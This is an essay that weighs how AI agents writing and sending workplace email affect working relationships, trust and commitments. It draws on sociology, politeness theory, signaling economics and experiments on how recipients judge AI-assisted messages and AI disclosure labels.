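News coverage has a stronger bias toward the dramatic. Yue's post drew nearly 10 million views, helped by the irony of her job title. Robb reviews gadgets for an audience and said he had gone into his experiment "like a guinea pig". Muse has millions of users, and a handful of stories can't show how often an agent embarrasses one of them, though they are better evidence of which failures are possible.

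A slightly cold reply doesn't make the news, and the person the agent writes for may never hear about it. If an agent sends Tom an email for Priya and he finds it a little brisk, he probably won't tell her, but he may be slower to help next time. Neither would post about it on a forum, because Priya wouldn't know there was a problem and Tom wouldn't know that an agent was involved.

Occasionally someone does describe a failure this small. Many OpenAI employees connect ChatGPT to the company's Slack, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in a remark that Willison (2026) quoted on August 1 that people really dislike it when a coworker's ChatGPT contacts them to ask for help, even though they would happily do the same work if the coworker asked. This is one executive's impression of one company, but he has little reason to exaggerate a complaint about his own product, and his colleagues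 are hardly hostile to AI. The requests he describes may contain no errors or leaks, and they may well go to the right person.

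## What does routine email do for a working relationship?

If Brockman is right, his colleagues get something from a coworker's own request that ChatGPT's version lacks. Sociologists and linguists suggested what that might be long before email existed. They mostly studied people talking face to face, and only some of their findings apply to email.

### Talk for the sake of contact

The anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski noticed while living in the Trobriand Islands during the First World War that much everyday talk conveyed no information. *Magic Science and Religion and Other Essays* (Malinowski, 1948) calls this phatic communion, speech in which "ties of union are created by a mere exchange of words". His examples include remarks about the weather and questions like "Where do you come from?", and he thought Europeans talked the same way in drawing rooms. He argued that people find another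 person's silence alarming and that almost any words will relieve the tension.

Plenty of office email is like this. A sender could delete "Hope you had a good weekend" and the recipient would lose no information. If the words hardly matter, an agent may seem suited to writing them. Malinowski gives this view some support, because he didn't think such talk needed sincere feeling and considered the sympathy in it openly fake on one side.

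But he did think it needed a listener. In his account, the speaker gets most of the pleasure, while the hearer waits with "slightly veiled impatience" for a turn to speak. If a colleague writes three lines about a difficult house move and an agent answers "Sounds exhausting, hope you're settling in!", the reply is suitable, but nobody has listened. If the colleague's agent wrote the three lines too, neither person has spent any time on the other.

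In *The Phatic Communication and Communion*, Zuckerman distinguishes the bond between people from the channels that keep them in touch, two ideas that scholars following Malinowski often confuse. An agent can keep a channel open, since a colleague who gets a quick "Got it" knows that the address works and the message arrived. It is much less clear that an agent can maintain a bond.

Malinowski was describing people talking face to face, though, and few office workers are alarmed when they get no email for three hours. His account helps explain why colleagues write friendly remarks with no content, but it doesn't establish how many an agent should send.

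### Face and the need for an answer

The sociologist Erving Goffman argued in *Interaction Ritual* (1967) that people claim face, or public standing, through the "line" that others assume they have taken. A line is a pattern of words and acts that expresses a view of the situation and of the people in it. People take a line whether they mean to or not, and then have to deal with the impression it made. So if an agent writes a breezy note in someone's name, recipients who don't know about the agent will take the breeziness as that person's own. They will also come to expect the tone the agent uses, so someone whose agent has been effusive for a month can't easily return to two-word replies without seeming annoyed.

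Goffman thought that anyone who volunteers a message takes a small risk, because the others may ignore it or find it foolish or presumptuous. He therefore thought somebody owes the speaker a reply, either to show that the message arrived and is acceptable or to object tactfully. In a footnote he adds the more practical reason that a reply confirms the others heard the statement correctly.

If someone hasn't opened a report, their agent can confirm that it arrived but can't truthfully reply, "Thanks, this looks great." The report's author might believe that reply and stop revising a section that needed more work.

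Goffman also argued that people use greetings to show that their relationship is still what it was when they last met, and that the enthusiasm makes up for the time apart. This fits how people write email. In *I Can’t Reply with That*, Robertson, Olteanu and colleagues (2021) interviewed 15 employees of a large technology company, some of whom dropped their greetings as a thread went on or left them out with longtime teammates. An agent that begins every message with "I hope this email finds you well" would write to close coworkers as if they had been out of touch for a long time.

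### Contacts who are not close

Many of the people in a work inbox are acquaintances. The sociologist Mark Granovetter defined the strength of a tie as a combination of time spent together, emotional intensity, confiding and favors exchanged. In a 1973 article, he reported on 54 people in a Boston suburb who had found a job through a contact. Only 16.7% had been seeing that contact at least twice a week, and 27.8% once a year or less. He argued that close friends tend to know the same people and hear the same news, while acquaintances move in different social circles.

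In Granovetter's cases, many of the helpful contacts were former workmates or college friends the job seeker had been in touch with only sporadically, and sometimes a chance meeting was enough to revive the tie. Weak ties apparently survive with very little contact, so these cases don't really support having an agent send every acquaintance a regular note. An agent could easily send 400 people a friendly note every quarter, but the recipients would probably soon treat these notes like newsletters.

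### How much politeness a request needs

Goffman quotes a British civil servant's cynical rule about feelings: the more important the person, the more they matter. A junior clerk's feelings could be ignored when the public interest required the clerk's removal, but those of a Permanent Secretary, the most senior official in a department, were a principal element in the situation. The linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, who built on Goffman's idea of face, included rank in a formula for how much politeness a request needs:

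W = D + P + R

W is the weight of the request, or how seriously it threatens someone's face. It is the sum of three numbers, each on a small scale: D, the social distance between the two people; P, the recipient's power over the sender; and R, the size of the request by the standards of their culture. When W is low, the sender can simply ask. As it rises, the sender should first add friendliness, then add apologies and ways to refuse, then only hint, and at the very top not ask at all.

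For example, an employee might want someone to check a ten-page report by Friday. On scales from 1 to 7, the size of this request might be 3. For a close colleague of equal rank, distance and power are both 1, so the total is 1 + 1 + 3 = 5. For a director, distance might be 4 and power 6, so the total is 4 + 6 + 3 = 13. "Can you check this by Friday?" is enough for the colleague. The director might get "I know this is a busy week, but if you have time before Friday, could you look over the attached report? If not, I can ask Sam." The longer version acknowledges that the request is a burden and makes refusing easy.

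However, simply adding the scores can give the wrong answer. On these scales, the largest request to the close colleague scores 1 + 1 + 7 = 9, and the smallest request to the director scores 4 + 6 + 1 = 11. Asking the director to sign a routine form would then need more delicacy than asking the colleague to cancel a vacation. Giving R more weight would help, but someone would have to decide how much.

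Distance may not work the way it does in the formula either. The linguist Nessa Wolfson observed that middle-class Americans took the most trouble over their wording with acquaintances and casual friends, and less with both strangers and intimates. She thought that strangers and intimates already know where they stand with each other. If she was right, wording matters most in the kind of relationship that is common in work email. The formula also has no separate term for whether two people like each other or quarreled last week. The linguist Sachiko Ide argued that Japanese speakers have to choose polite forms to suit the relationship and the setting even when they aren't imposing on anyone.

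Robertson and colleagues' experiments offer a rough check on the role of power. They showed 259 people short emails with replies and varied who had supposedly written the email. People would have sent 35.6% of the replies unchanged to a supervisor and 39.6% to a parent. This difference fits the formula, but it is only four percentage points, and the content of the reply mattered far more. The experiments also used replies rather than requests, so they are weak evidence either way.

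### Suggested replies between strangers

Researchers have used Smart Reply and similar systems to study how machine-written pleasantries affect real conversations, but the findings may not hold for agents that write whole emails.

In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (2023), Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues had 219 pairs of strangers chat by text. All were crowdworkers, people who do small online jobs for pay, and each pair had to agree on three ways their platform could better handle unfairly rejected work. The researchers randomly chose, separately for each person, whether to show them reply suggestions from Google's system. Nobody knew whether their partner had suggestions or which of their partner's messages were suggested. People with suggestions sent 10.2% more messages per minute, and suggestions made up 14.3% of all messages.

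Afterwards the participants rated their partners. Access to the suggestions was random, so the researchers used it as an instrumental variable, which is something that changes how much people use suggestions but affects the ratings only through that use. Simply comparing heavy and light users would be misleading, because people who like ready-made replies may also be friendlier or lazier. The researchers instead compared the ratings of partners who had access with the ratings of those who didn't, and divided the difference by how much more the first group used suggestions.

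By this method, using suggestions made a partner seem more cooperative and closer, but no more dominant. The size of the benefit is very uncertain. For cooperation, the 95% range runs from a slight gain to one about ten times as large.

Believing that a partner used suggestions had the opposite association. People saw a partner as less cooperative, less close and more dominant the more they thought that partner was using suggestions. Their guesses were poor, and believed use had a correlation of only 0.22 with actual use. Hohenstein and colleagues suggest that people who appear to use AI are viewed less favorably as a result. That may be true, but participants who already found a partner cold could have concluded that AI wrote the cold messages. Experiments that label messages as AI-written are a better test.

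The evidence on tone is mixed. Only one of two experiments supports the idea that the positive tone of machine suggestions spreads to what people write themselves. In the first, when partners used more suggestions, people wrote more positively, even in the messages they typed themselves. In the second, with 291 pairs, the researchers gave both people positive suggestions, negative ones, Google's or none. Conversations were more negative with negative suggestions than with positive ones, but the differences almost disappeared when the researchers counted only messages people typed themselves. Google's suggestions did not make conversations measurably more positive than no suggestions.

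The conversations lasted about seven minutes, and the partners were anonymous. Goffman noted that people who won't deal with each other again are free to present themselves in a way that later events would discredit. A crowdworker could tap an enthusiastic reply and never have to live up to it, but someone who sends one to a colleague may be reminded of it the next week.

More recent work only partly fills this gap. *Human 2.0?*, a 2026 review, reports that in studies of imagined messages, AI help tends to make a sender seem less authentic and less willing to make an effort, while results from live conversations are more varied. But its evidence on live conversations includes Hohenstein and colleagues' experiments, so the review does not independently confirm them.

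Miura, Matsumoto and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions*, tested a newer kind of tool that uses a language model to turn an incoming email into a few multiple-choice questions, then drafts a reply from the user's answers. They ran a controlled experiment with 12 people and a field study with eight. Replying took less effort than with a tool that needed written prompts, and the quality of the replies was no worse.

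Miura and colleagues had expected users to feel more distant from the people they wrote to. Users did feel less in control, but interviews in the field study suggested that they may have felt closer, because they thought they were communicating more and better. The interviews were with eight senders, so they don't show how the correspondents felt. Still, this tool makes its user consider what the other person asked and decide on an answer, so a person continues to do some of the listening that Malinowski described.

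### What people change in a suggested reply

Robertson and colleagues wrote 132 short exchanges with replies they expected to cause problems. Most of the replies were real suggestions from a large email provider, some of them slightly edited. Participants changed the reply in 70.2% of cases. Their changes show what they thought was missing, but the figure isn't a failure rate for suggestions in general, because the researchers chose replies likely to cause problems.

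People who edited the replies were seven times more likely to add words than to remove them. When they corrected an impolite reply, they added about seven words on average. They put "thanks" or "thank you" into 16.4% of the replies they changed and "sorry" into 10.9%. In the interviews, people said that a bare "no" looks cold and that they would give a reason. Any system would find it hard to supply that reason, because often only the person declining knows it.

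Participants toned down gushing replies, so more warmth was not always better. Replies that expressed the wrong emotion, such as "That's too bad" in response to a clean bill of health, were the least appropriate, even compared with impolite ones.

Suggestions also affected tone in a workplace experiment. In *Who Wrote this?*, Wenker (2023) asked 346 employees of two German companies to answer 12 emails taken from a sales manager's inbox. Some saw suggestions written by AI and others saw suggestions written by staff. On a scale from -1 to 1, the AI suggestions had an average positivity of 0.55 and the human ones 0.36. Replies averaged 0.58 among employees who saw AI suggestions and 0.47 among those who saw human ones. Wenker concludes that the suggestions primed people to be more positive. But employees accepted a suggestion about nine times out of ten, so their replies would have matched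 its tone even if the suggestion hadn't changed what they wanted to say.

The emails people chose to answer in their own words are more informative. When Wenker gave a third group only a few seconds per email, everyone used a suggested reply, most often "You're welcome!", to answer a note thanking them for some documents. But 46% typed their own reply to an email that asked two questions. One participant in the study wouldn't have answered the thank-you note at all.

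### Which upkeep can an agent take over?

A prompt acknowledgement is the easiest email to delegate to an agent. The employees Robertson and colleagues interviewed found suggested replies most useful for simple confirmations, often at the end of a thread. Speed also has some value. Miura and colleagues cite research by Kalman and Rafaeli in which people who answered business emails faster seemed more credible. An agent can reply quickly at little risk if it confirms only what it knows, such as that a file has arrived.

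Remembering dates is also easy to delegate, and calendars and secretaries have long done it. If an agent mentions on Monday that a colleague is back from parental leave, its principal can write or stop by. Little is lost, because the principal still decides to get in touch and knows afterwards that they did.

If the agent writes and sends the welcome itself, the colleague may reply with news about the baby that the principal doesn't see, or thank the principal in the corridor for a message the principal doesn't know about. Routine email keeps the sender informed as well as the recipient. People learn from it who has been ill, who has moved and who is worried about a project. A principal who hands over the whole exchange loses this knowledge, even if nobody finds out about the agent.

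Other messages imply that the sender has done something. A condolence implies the sender has thought about the loss, and detailed thanks for comments on a draft imply the sender has read them. An agent can help word such a message, but if the sender hasn't done the thinking or reading, the message implies something false.

Priya's agent could tell Tom within minutes that his email has arrived and remind Priya that his department has just been through a difficult audit. She should ask him about the audit herself, because his answer may explain why he wants to hand over the reporting job.

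## What does a message show about its sender once a machine may have written it?

A message that implies care or attention is a signal, and in 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained when people can reasonably trust a signal. An act reveals a hidden quality if it is easier for people who have the quality than for people who lack it. In his main example, education, an employer can learn about applicants' ability even from a degree that teaches nothing useful, provided that able people find it easier to earn.

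The same reasoning works for email. Suppose that a colleague would spend up to 30 minutes to earn the good opinion of a report's author. Writing thoughtful comments takes ten minutes for someone who has already read the report and an hour for someone who has to read it first. Only the person who has read it will bother, so the author can conclude that anyone who sends comments has read the report. If an agent can read the report and write the comments, both people can send them with a click. The comments may still be useful, but the author can no longer tell from them who read the report.

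*Blissful (A)Ignorance* (Zhu and Molnar, 2025) says a signal looks costly when it is hard to fake, others can verify it, and the sender gives something up for it. A handwritten apology has more of all three qualities than a text message. An AI-written email has very little of any of them, even when it is well written.

### What happened to cover letters

Job applications provide the best evidence of what happens when writing becomes easy. On Freelancer.com, people bid for short jobs with a price and a brief proposal. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) measured how closely proposals for coding jobs matched the job posts. Before language models were common, a proposal that matched the post better by one standard deviation improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the price by $26, on bids of $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring because it took effort, and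 workers who made that effort were more likely to finish the job. After AI writing spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job.

Workers who still wrote their own letters lost out too. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied a writing tool that the site introduced in April 2023. Workers used it for only 16.8% of letters, but the correlation between tailoring a letter and getting a callback fell by 52%. It fell even for letters written without the tool, because employers couldn't tell them apart from the others. Employers relied more on workers' past ratings, which favors people who are already established.

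Colleagues usually know more about each other than an employer on Freelancer.com knows about a bidder. Tom has worked with Priya for years, so one thank-you note won't change his opinion of her much. A new employee known mainly through email has more to lose.

### What an AI label does to an apology

Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* that AI help lowers a message's diagnosticity, which is how strongly it separates one kind of sender from another. By their account, a recipient who learns that AI helped with an apology treats it as weaker evidence that the sender is warm, rather than as evidence that the sender is cold and calculating.

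The two explanations differ most clearly in what they predict about unpleasant messages. If AI help looks bad in itself, someone who uses it to write a message blaming others should seem even colder than someone who writes the same message alone. But if AI help only makes the message weaker evidence of what the sender is like, the person who used it should seem less cold.

The researchers ran two experiments with 399 people in total. Participants imagined that they and a friend named John belonged to a community group that was planning a neighborhood fair. One of them organized the fair and the other suggested changes, which people at the next meeting harshly criticized. John then sent a short message apologizing for his suggestions or blaming the participant's. Half the participants saw a label under the message that read "parts of this message were written with the help of AI". The wording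 was otherwise the same, and ChatGPT had written all the messages.

In the first experiment, 119 people rated from 1 to 9 how likely a warm person would be to communicate as John did, and then how likely a cold person would be to do so. The researchers turned the two ratings into a signal-validity score:

signal validity for warmth = warm rating / (warm rating + cold rating)

Someone who answers 9 for a warm person and 3 for a cold one gives the message a score of 9 / (9 + 3) = 0.75. A score of 0.50 means the message doesn't help tell warm people from cold ones, and a lower score means it suggests a cold sender.

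The apology scored 0.75 on average without the label and 0.50 with it. The blaming message's score rose from 0.39 to 0.50, in the direction Khadpe and colleagues predicted, but the change was not statistically significant.

In the second experiment, 280 people rated John himself, and the researchers added a message of thanks and a boastful one. These are the average warmth ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7:

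| Message | No label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Boast | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

The label clearly made John seem less warm when he gave thanks or apologized. The small increases in warmth when he boasted or blamed could easily be chance. This is good evidence that AI help doesn't damage every message equally, but not that it softens a harsh one. John's unlabeled boast and blame already scored close to the middle of the scale, so there was little coldness to soften.

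John's average competence rating fell from 4.70 to 4.09 when people saw the AI label, with no clear difference between kinds of message. Asked why he had used AI, 73 of the 139 people who saw the label thought he needed help finding the words. Only 11 mentioned laziness, and nine mentioned a lack of regard for the other person.

### Reading the scores as odds

A score of 0.75 is like odds of 3 to 1 that a message came from a warm person. Suppose a recipient starts out 50% sure that the sender is warm, which is odds of 1 to 1. The apology triples those odds, so the recipient becomes 75% sure. With the AI label, the score is 0.50, so the odds stay at 1 to 1 and the recipient learns nothing about the sender's warmth.

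The label matters less between people who already trust each other. A recipient who is 90% sure starts with odds of 9 to 1, and an unlabeled apology raises them to 27 to 1, or about 96%. With the label, the recipient's belief ends up about six percentage points lower than without it, instead of 25 points lower.

This is only an illustration, because the ratings aren't real probabilities. Something rated 8 isn't necessarily twice as likely as something rated 4. The scale also runs from 1 to 9, so the odds can't exceed 9 to 1, even if a participant thinks a cold person would practically never apologize. An average of 0.50 can also hide disagreement, since some participants may have found the labeled apology warm and others cold.

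The second experiment suggests that apologizing still makes a sender seem warmer than blaming does, even when the message is labeled as AI-assisted. Participants rated John's warmth at 4.75 when he apologized with AI help and 4.22 when he blamed with it, so they took some account of what he said.

John is also a friend in a neighborhood group, and nobody in the story is anyone's boss. Office workers might be more forgiving because they expect colleagues to save time, or less forgiving because an apology from a manager can affect their job.

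### Praise from a manager

Peter Cardon and Anthony Coman tested how 1,100 professionals responded to messages from managers. According to the University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?*, participants read versions of a congratulatory email that were said to involve low, medium or high AI assistance. With low assistance, 83% considered the supervisor sincere, compared with 40% to 52% with high assistance. Most participants still found the message professional when assistance was high, though that share also fell, from 95% to between 69% and 73%.

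Cardon says there is "almost no penalty" if employees think a manager used AI for a little editing. That may be too optimistic, because the reported figures compare different amounts of AI help and don't show how a manager who used none would have scored.

Participants were more lenient about their own use of AI than about a manager's. Cardon's explanation, in USC Marshall's *AI-Assisted Emails May Put Trustworthiness at Risk in Workplace Communications*, is that people assume they would check their own email carefully but imagine that a manager didn't want to take the time. A manager who finds an AI draft acceptable is therefore a poor judge of how the team will react to it.

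Congratulations are meant to show warmth, so these results fit Khadpe and colleagues' account. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues, 2025) fits it too. In that study, 261 people in Japan read texts ranging from a thank-you letter to an encyclopedia entry and rated each text's author. The researchers then highlighted the sentences that AI had supposedly written and asked for the ratings again. Ratings of trustworthiness, caring, competence and likability generally fell, most steeply for social and personal writing. People who knew more about AI were more tolerant. Asking the same questions twice may have encouraged participants to change their answers, so the drops could be exaggerated.

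One small experiment, reported in Diamond's *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024), seems to contradict this. In it, 26 people, mostly science and engineering students, rated 18 text messages with randomly assigned labels. Labels about AI help made no significant difference to ratings of tone, clarity or how well the writer conveyed their intent. With so few participants, Diamond could have missed a modest effect. Participants also rated the messages and not the senders, and a recipient can find a thank-you note friendly and clear but still think less of the sender for not writing it.

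### Who gets the blame for using AI

All these participants knew, or thought they knew, that AI was involved, but recipients at work often don't. Zhu and Molnar had 647 Americans judge "Alex", who had sent them an email such as feedback on a marketing project or thanks for a friend's help. They told one group that Alex wrote every word, a second that a chatbot wrote the whole email, and a third that it could be either. They told a fourth group nothing about AI.

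Alex's average score, relative to the average for all participants, was 0.39 when participants were told that Alex wrote the email and -0.94 when they were told that Alex had sent unedited AI text, a very large difference. Participants who were told nothing about AI gave Alex an average of 0.43, about the same as those told that Alex wrote the email. Those told that either Alex or AI could have written it gave an average of 0.13.

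Zhu and Molnar treat an uncertain impression as a weighted average:

uncertain impression = p × impression of an AI user + (1 − p) × impression of a human writer

Here p is the recipient's implied estimate of the chance that AI wrote the message, and solving for it gives about 19%. The researchers call this overly trusting, because 46% of the participants had used AI for a message to somebody in the previous two weeks. But participants had done so on only 2.25 of those 14 days on average, and presumably not for every message, so a guess of 19% may have been quite reasonable in November 2024. The stronger finding is that people who heard nothing about AI seem not to have considered it at all.

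Once people become suspicious, they can easily suspect the wrong person. In *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman (2024) showed participants press releases attributed to invented freelance writers. Humans had written all of them, but the researchers made half sound more like AI by adding wordy sentences and rare words, such as "affable villagers" for "friendly villagers". Participants thought AI had written 42.2% of the releases under men's names and 35.3% of those under women's. They suspected Black and white writers at similar rates. They suspected writers with East Asian names more often than white Americans (42.0% against 35.1%), but this difference was no longer significant after controlling for writing style.

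Participants who strongly suspected AI rated their likelihood of hiring the writer at about 40 out of 100, compared with 70 to 80 when they didn't suspect it. As in the chat experiments with suggested replies, dislike may have caused some of the suspicion. Still, because other people use agents, a person who naturally writes formal, wordy English could lose credit for an email they spent half an hour writing themselves.

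### Should the recipient know?

Recipients have practical reasons to want to know that an agent wrote to them. Knowing this lets them check an odd detail before acting on it and decide how much personal news to put in their reply. Senders see less need for disclosure. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) reports that people considered disclosure much less necessary when they took the writer's side than when they took the reader's. The amount of effort the writer had put in made little difference to their judgments.

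Principals also have a selfish reason to disclose that an AI agent wrote a message. *Honest labels for AI-assisted correspondence* (2026), a blog post by someone who built their own agents, points out that human staff who drafted letters for an executive almost never invented a fact, while an AI agent sometimes does. If an invented detail goes out as the principal's own writing, people will trust the messages the principal did write a little less.

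In *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) describe 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people, in which those who admitted using AI were trusted less. The academic paper, *The transparency dilemma* (2025), reports that neither rewording the admission nor making it mandatory prevented this. But people lost the most trust when somebody else revealed that they had used AI.

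Schilke and Reimann conclude that being open may be the better policy, but that depends on the chance of exposure. Suppose that disclosure lowers trust in the sender by 10 points and exposure lowers it by 25. On trust alone, hiding the agent is the better choice as long as the chance of exposure is below 40%, though it still deceives a colleague. If each email has an independent 5% chance of exposure, the chance of at least one exposure over 20 emails is about 64%. Someone who uses AI for one awkward note may therefore avoid exposure, but someone whose agent writes every day probably won't.

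According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*, EU law has required companies that provide AI systems to make sure people know when they are interacting with one since August 2, 2026. William Fry, a law firm, reads the European Commission's nonbinding guidelines as covering agents wherever contact with a person is reasonably foreseeable, which surely includes email to colleagues. It is less clear what the law requires of the agent's provider when Priya reads a draft and sends it herself. According to the European Commission, a separate rule on labeling AI text covers text published on matters of public interest, so it would rarely apply to office email.

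### What a label should say

Conduit, a company that sells messaging agents, adds a sign-off such as "Acme Rentals's AI" to messages its agents send automatically. It adds nothing when a person has approved the draft, because it considers that person the sender. This is a sensible way to assign responsibility, but a recipient may also want to know who did the thinking, since a manager can approve a page of praise written by an agent in a few seconds.

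Saying only that the sender is an AI leaves out a lot. In September 2026, an agent that called itself Christopher emailed Jonas Kgomo with advice about a publishing tool and said it was AI. In *When the Senders Are Machines*, Kgomo writes that he still couldn't tell whether a person had decided to contact him, or who would take responsibility if he answered. The agents that thanked Rob Pike also disclosed that they were AI, but that hardly helped.

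A more useful label would describe the person's part, for example "Priya's agent sent this automatically" or "Priya wrote the main points and AI polished the wording". Khadpe and colleagues suggest that software could also show how long someone struggled with a message. Researchers would need to test whether recipients value this. The indicator would also have to be hard to fake, because an agent can add "I thought about this all weekend" to an email as easily as it writes the rest.

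### Will the penalty last?

Some of the penalty may disappear as AI becomes ordinary. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026), Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues had 447 software engineers at Microsoft review code randomly labeled with the author's rank and whether the author had used AI. Of these engineers, 97.8% used AI to write code themselves. The AI label had no detectable effect on how competent or lazy they thought the author was, although they rated authors with a junior title as less competent for identical code. Butler and colleagues also cite research by Gai and colleagues at a large Chinese technology company, where only reviewers who hadn't adopted AI penalized people for using it.

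Some of the Microsoft engineers may have missed the label, which was part of a short note beside the code, and the researchers didn't check who had noticed it. The general public is also less relaxed about AI than these engineers. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), people in the United States and Britain judged political messages a little over a third of a standard deviation less appropriate when AI was involved.

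Code is also a favorable case, because a reviewer can judge its quality by reading it and nobody expects it to show affection. The lower competence ratings that John received may well fade in offices where everyone uses AI, because using it will no longer suggest that a person can't write. The loss of warmth is a different problem, because a thank-you that took no effort is weak evidence of gratitude, even to a recipient who has no objection to AI.

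If everyone assumes that an agent wrote a message, admitting it may not hurt the sender, but only because unlabeled messages have lost their value too. Zhu and Molnar's formula shows how this could happen. With their figures, recipients who think there is a 19% chance that the sender used AI give an unlabeled message a score of about 0.13. The score falls to about -0.28 at 50% and to -0.94 at 100%, the same as for a sender who admits using AI. The lowest score should rise if people stop disapproving of AI, but people who write their own thank-you messages will still have trouble getting credit for doing so.

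A few people already make this assumption. The investor Tomasz Tunguz has started getting emails that begin "Hi, Tomasz or Tomasz's agent". In *Is This Tomasz's Agent?*, Tunguz (2026) also mentions a friend who now sends voice memos to prove that he is the one talking. Tunguz notes that software can clone a voice from thirty seconds of audio, so voice memos may soon stop being proof too. Cardon expects people to want more conversations in person, where they can judge the warmth of a relationship for themselves. To show Tom that she values his help, Priya can walk over to his desk, which still takes ten minutes of her time.

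## How does an email commit its sender, or avoid committing?

If Priya talks to Tom at his desk, he also has no written answer to forward. Once she replies by email, Tom can plan around what she wrote and the director can hold her to it, even if she didn't mean to promise anything.

### Promises without the word "promise"

In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), the philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out that people use some sentences to do things rather than to describe them. Someone who says "I promise to be there" makes a promise by saying so. Promising, requesting and warning are examples of what philosophers call speech acts. The philosopher John Searle later listed the conditions for a sincere promise. The speaker must be talking about their own future action, the listener must want it done, and the speaker must intend to do it and to take on an obligation.

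Tom can't observe Priya's intentions. Austin thought that an insincere promise is still a promise, so a lack of intention wouldn't release her. She would have a better excuse if her agent had agreed to the job without her knowledge. Austin also held that some acts fail because the wrong person performs them, as when a stranger grabs the bottle at a ship's launch and names the ship. But the guests can see that he is a stranger, while Tom sees only Priya's name.

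An agent can make a promise even if it never uses the word "promise". Flores, Graves and colleagues (1988) note in *Computer Systems and the Design of Organizational Interaction* that "Okay", "You're the boss", a nod or even a silence that both people understand can be a promise.

### An email system with a Promise button

Flores and his colleagues, including the computer scientist Terry Winograd, built The Coordinator, a commercial email system based on speech acts. When a user who wanted something opened a "Request", the software prompted the user for the dates by which the other person should respond and finish. The recipient picked an answer from a menu that included Promise, Counter-offer, Decline and Commit-to-commit, which was for replies like "I'll let you know by Thursday if I can do it."

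If the recipient chose Promise, the software supplied the sentence "I promise to do as you request", which they could edit or send as it was. After that, Decline disappeared from their menu, and they could get out of the promise only by openly canceling it. The software could list everything a user had promised and everyone who was waiting for an answer by using the labels people chose, without trying to understand the text of their messages.

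The designers admitted that the labels also took away some useful vagueness. A sender could no longer leave it unclear whether a message was a request, which made it hard to suggest an idea and see if anyone took it up. Senders could leave a message unlabeled, but that suggested they weren't asking for anything. Flores and colleagues accepted that vagueness has an important social purpose in some conversations, and thought people should have those by voice. They also found that the system worked best where people felt secure in their position and knew which requests they could safely refuse. Priya may not feel that secure with the director reading along.

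The best-known criticism of the system was more about power than tact. In *Do Categories Have Politics?*, Suchman (1993) argued that the system imposed discipline on employees by pressing them to declare their intentions and keeping a record that others could use against them. She also cited field reports that people used some parts of the system and ignored others.

Winograd (1994), in *Categories, Disciplines, and Social Coordination*, replied that making commitments explicit is like bookkeeping. His grandfather ran a small business out of his pocket, which worked until the business grew and he needed records. But Winograd conceded that systems for making commitments explicit had worked much better for managing engineering changes at a manufacturer than for researchers at a telecommunications laboratory.

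A record of promises is useful, but showing it to everyone can be awkward. Grudin's *Groupware and Social Dynamics* (1994) describes a meeting scheduler that failed because it required people to say how important each meeting was, and they didn't want to admit publicly that some of theirs were unimportant.

An email agent could keep a private record of its user's commitments. It could remind Priya that she owes Tom an answer and has promised him nothing else, while Tom gets an ordinary email with no label. But the agent would have to work out from the text what she had promised, and The Coordinator's designers deliberately left that interpretation to people.

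### Why people stay vague

The communication scholar Eric Eisenberg argued in 1984 that clarity, which most advice about office writing favors, is a poor standard for judging communication in organizations, because people there have several goals at once that often conflict. He used the term "strategic ambiguity" for deliberately choosing wording that can be read in more than one way, and thought organizations couldn't do without it.

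He gave three reasons. People who disagree about details can unite behind a loose statement such as "customers come first". Loose goals also make change easier, since people can adapt without appearing to abandon what they said before. And ambiguity helps people who already have standing to keep it, partly because they can disown an interpretation that turns out badly.

Eisenberg thought ambiguity depends on the sender and the reader as well as the words. "Let's come back to this after the budget" may be clear to Tom if he and Priya have just discussed it, but mean very little to the director. An agent that only looks for vague words would miss this difference.

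Research since then reveals more about companies than about individual emails. Selivanovskikh, Giardino and colleagues reviewed 22 empirical studies in *Strategic ambiguity* (2025), chosen mainly for their focus on whole firms. They found that organizations use ambiguity to encourage collaboration, stay flexible, keep control, and protect themselves from legal trouble or a bad reputation.

Control is the least attractive of these aims. The Institute for Public Relations' *Ambiguous Communication* summarizes Annette Markham's 1996 study of a small design company. The study examined the concern that employees may not feel free to give their opinions when someone with power over them sends a vague message. "Use your own judgment" can be a generous thing to say, but when a manager says it, it can also mean that the employee takes the blame.

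### What a hint is worth

People are also indirect when they can't tell how the other person will react. Pinker, Nowak and Lee, in *The logic of indirect speech* (2008), explain this with the example of a driver who has run a red light and is thinking of bribing the police officer, but doesn't know whether the officer is honest. Suppose the bribe is $50, the ticket is $200, and an arrest for bribery would cost $5,000.

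| The driver | Corrupt officer | Honest officer | Average cost if half of officers are honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | $200 ticket | $200 ticket | $200 |
| Openly offers a bribe | $50 bribe | $5,000 arrest | $2,525 |
| Hints at a bribe | $50 bribe | $200 ticket | $125 |

If q is the share of honest officers, the average costs are:

open offer = q × arrest + (1 − q) × bribe

hint = q × ticket + (1 − q) × bribe

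With these figures, an open offer beats silence only if fewer than about 3% of officers are honest. The hint beats both whenever the officer could be either honest or dishonest.

The result assumes that corrupt officers act on hints that honest officers let pass. Pinker and his coauthors think this is realistic because an honest officer who makes an arrest over an ambiguous remark may lose in court. If both kinds of officer became steadily more likely to react as the offer became plainer, and did so in the same way, the driver should either stay silent or make the offer openly rather than hint.

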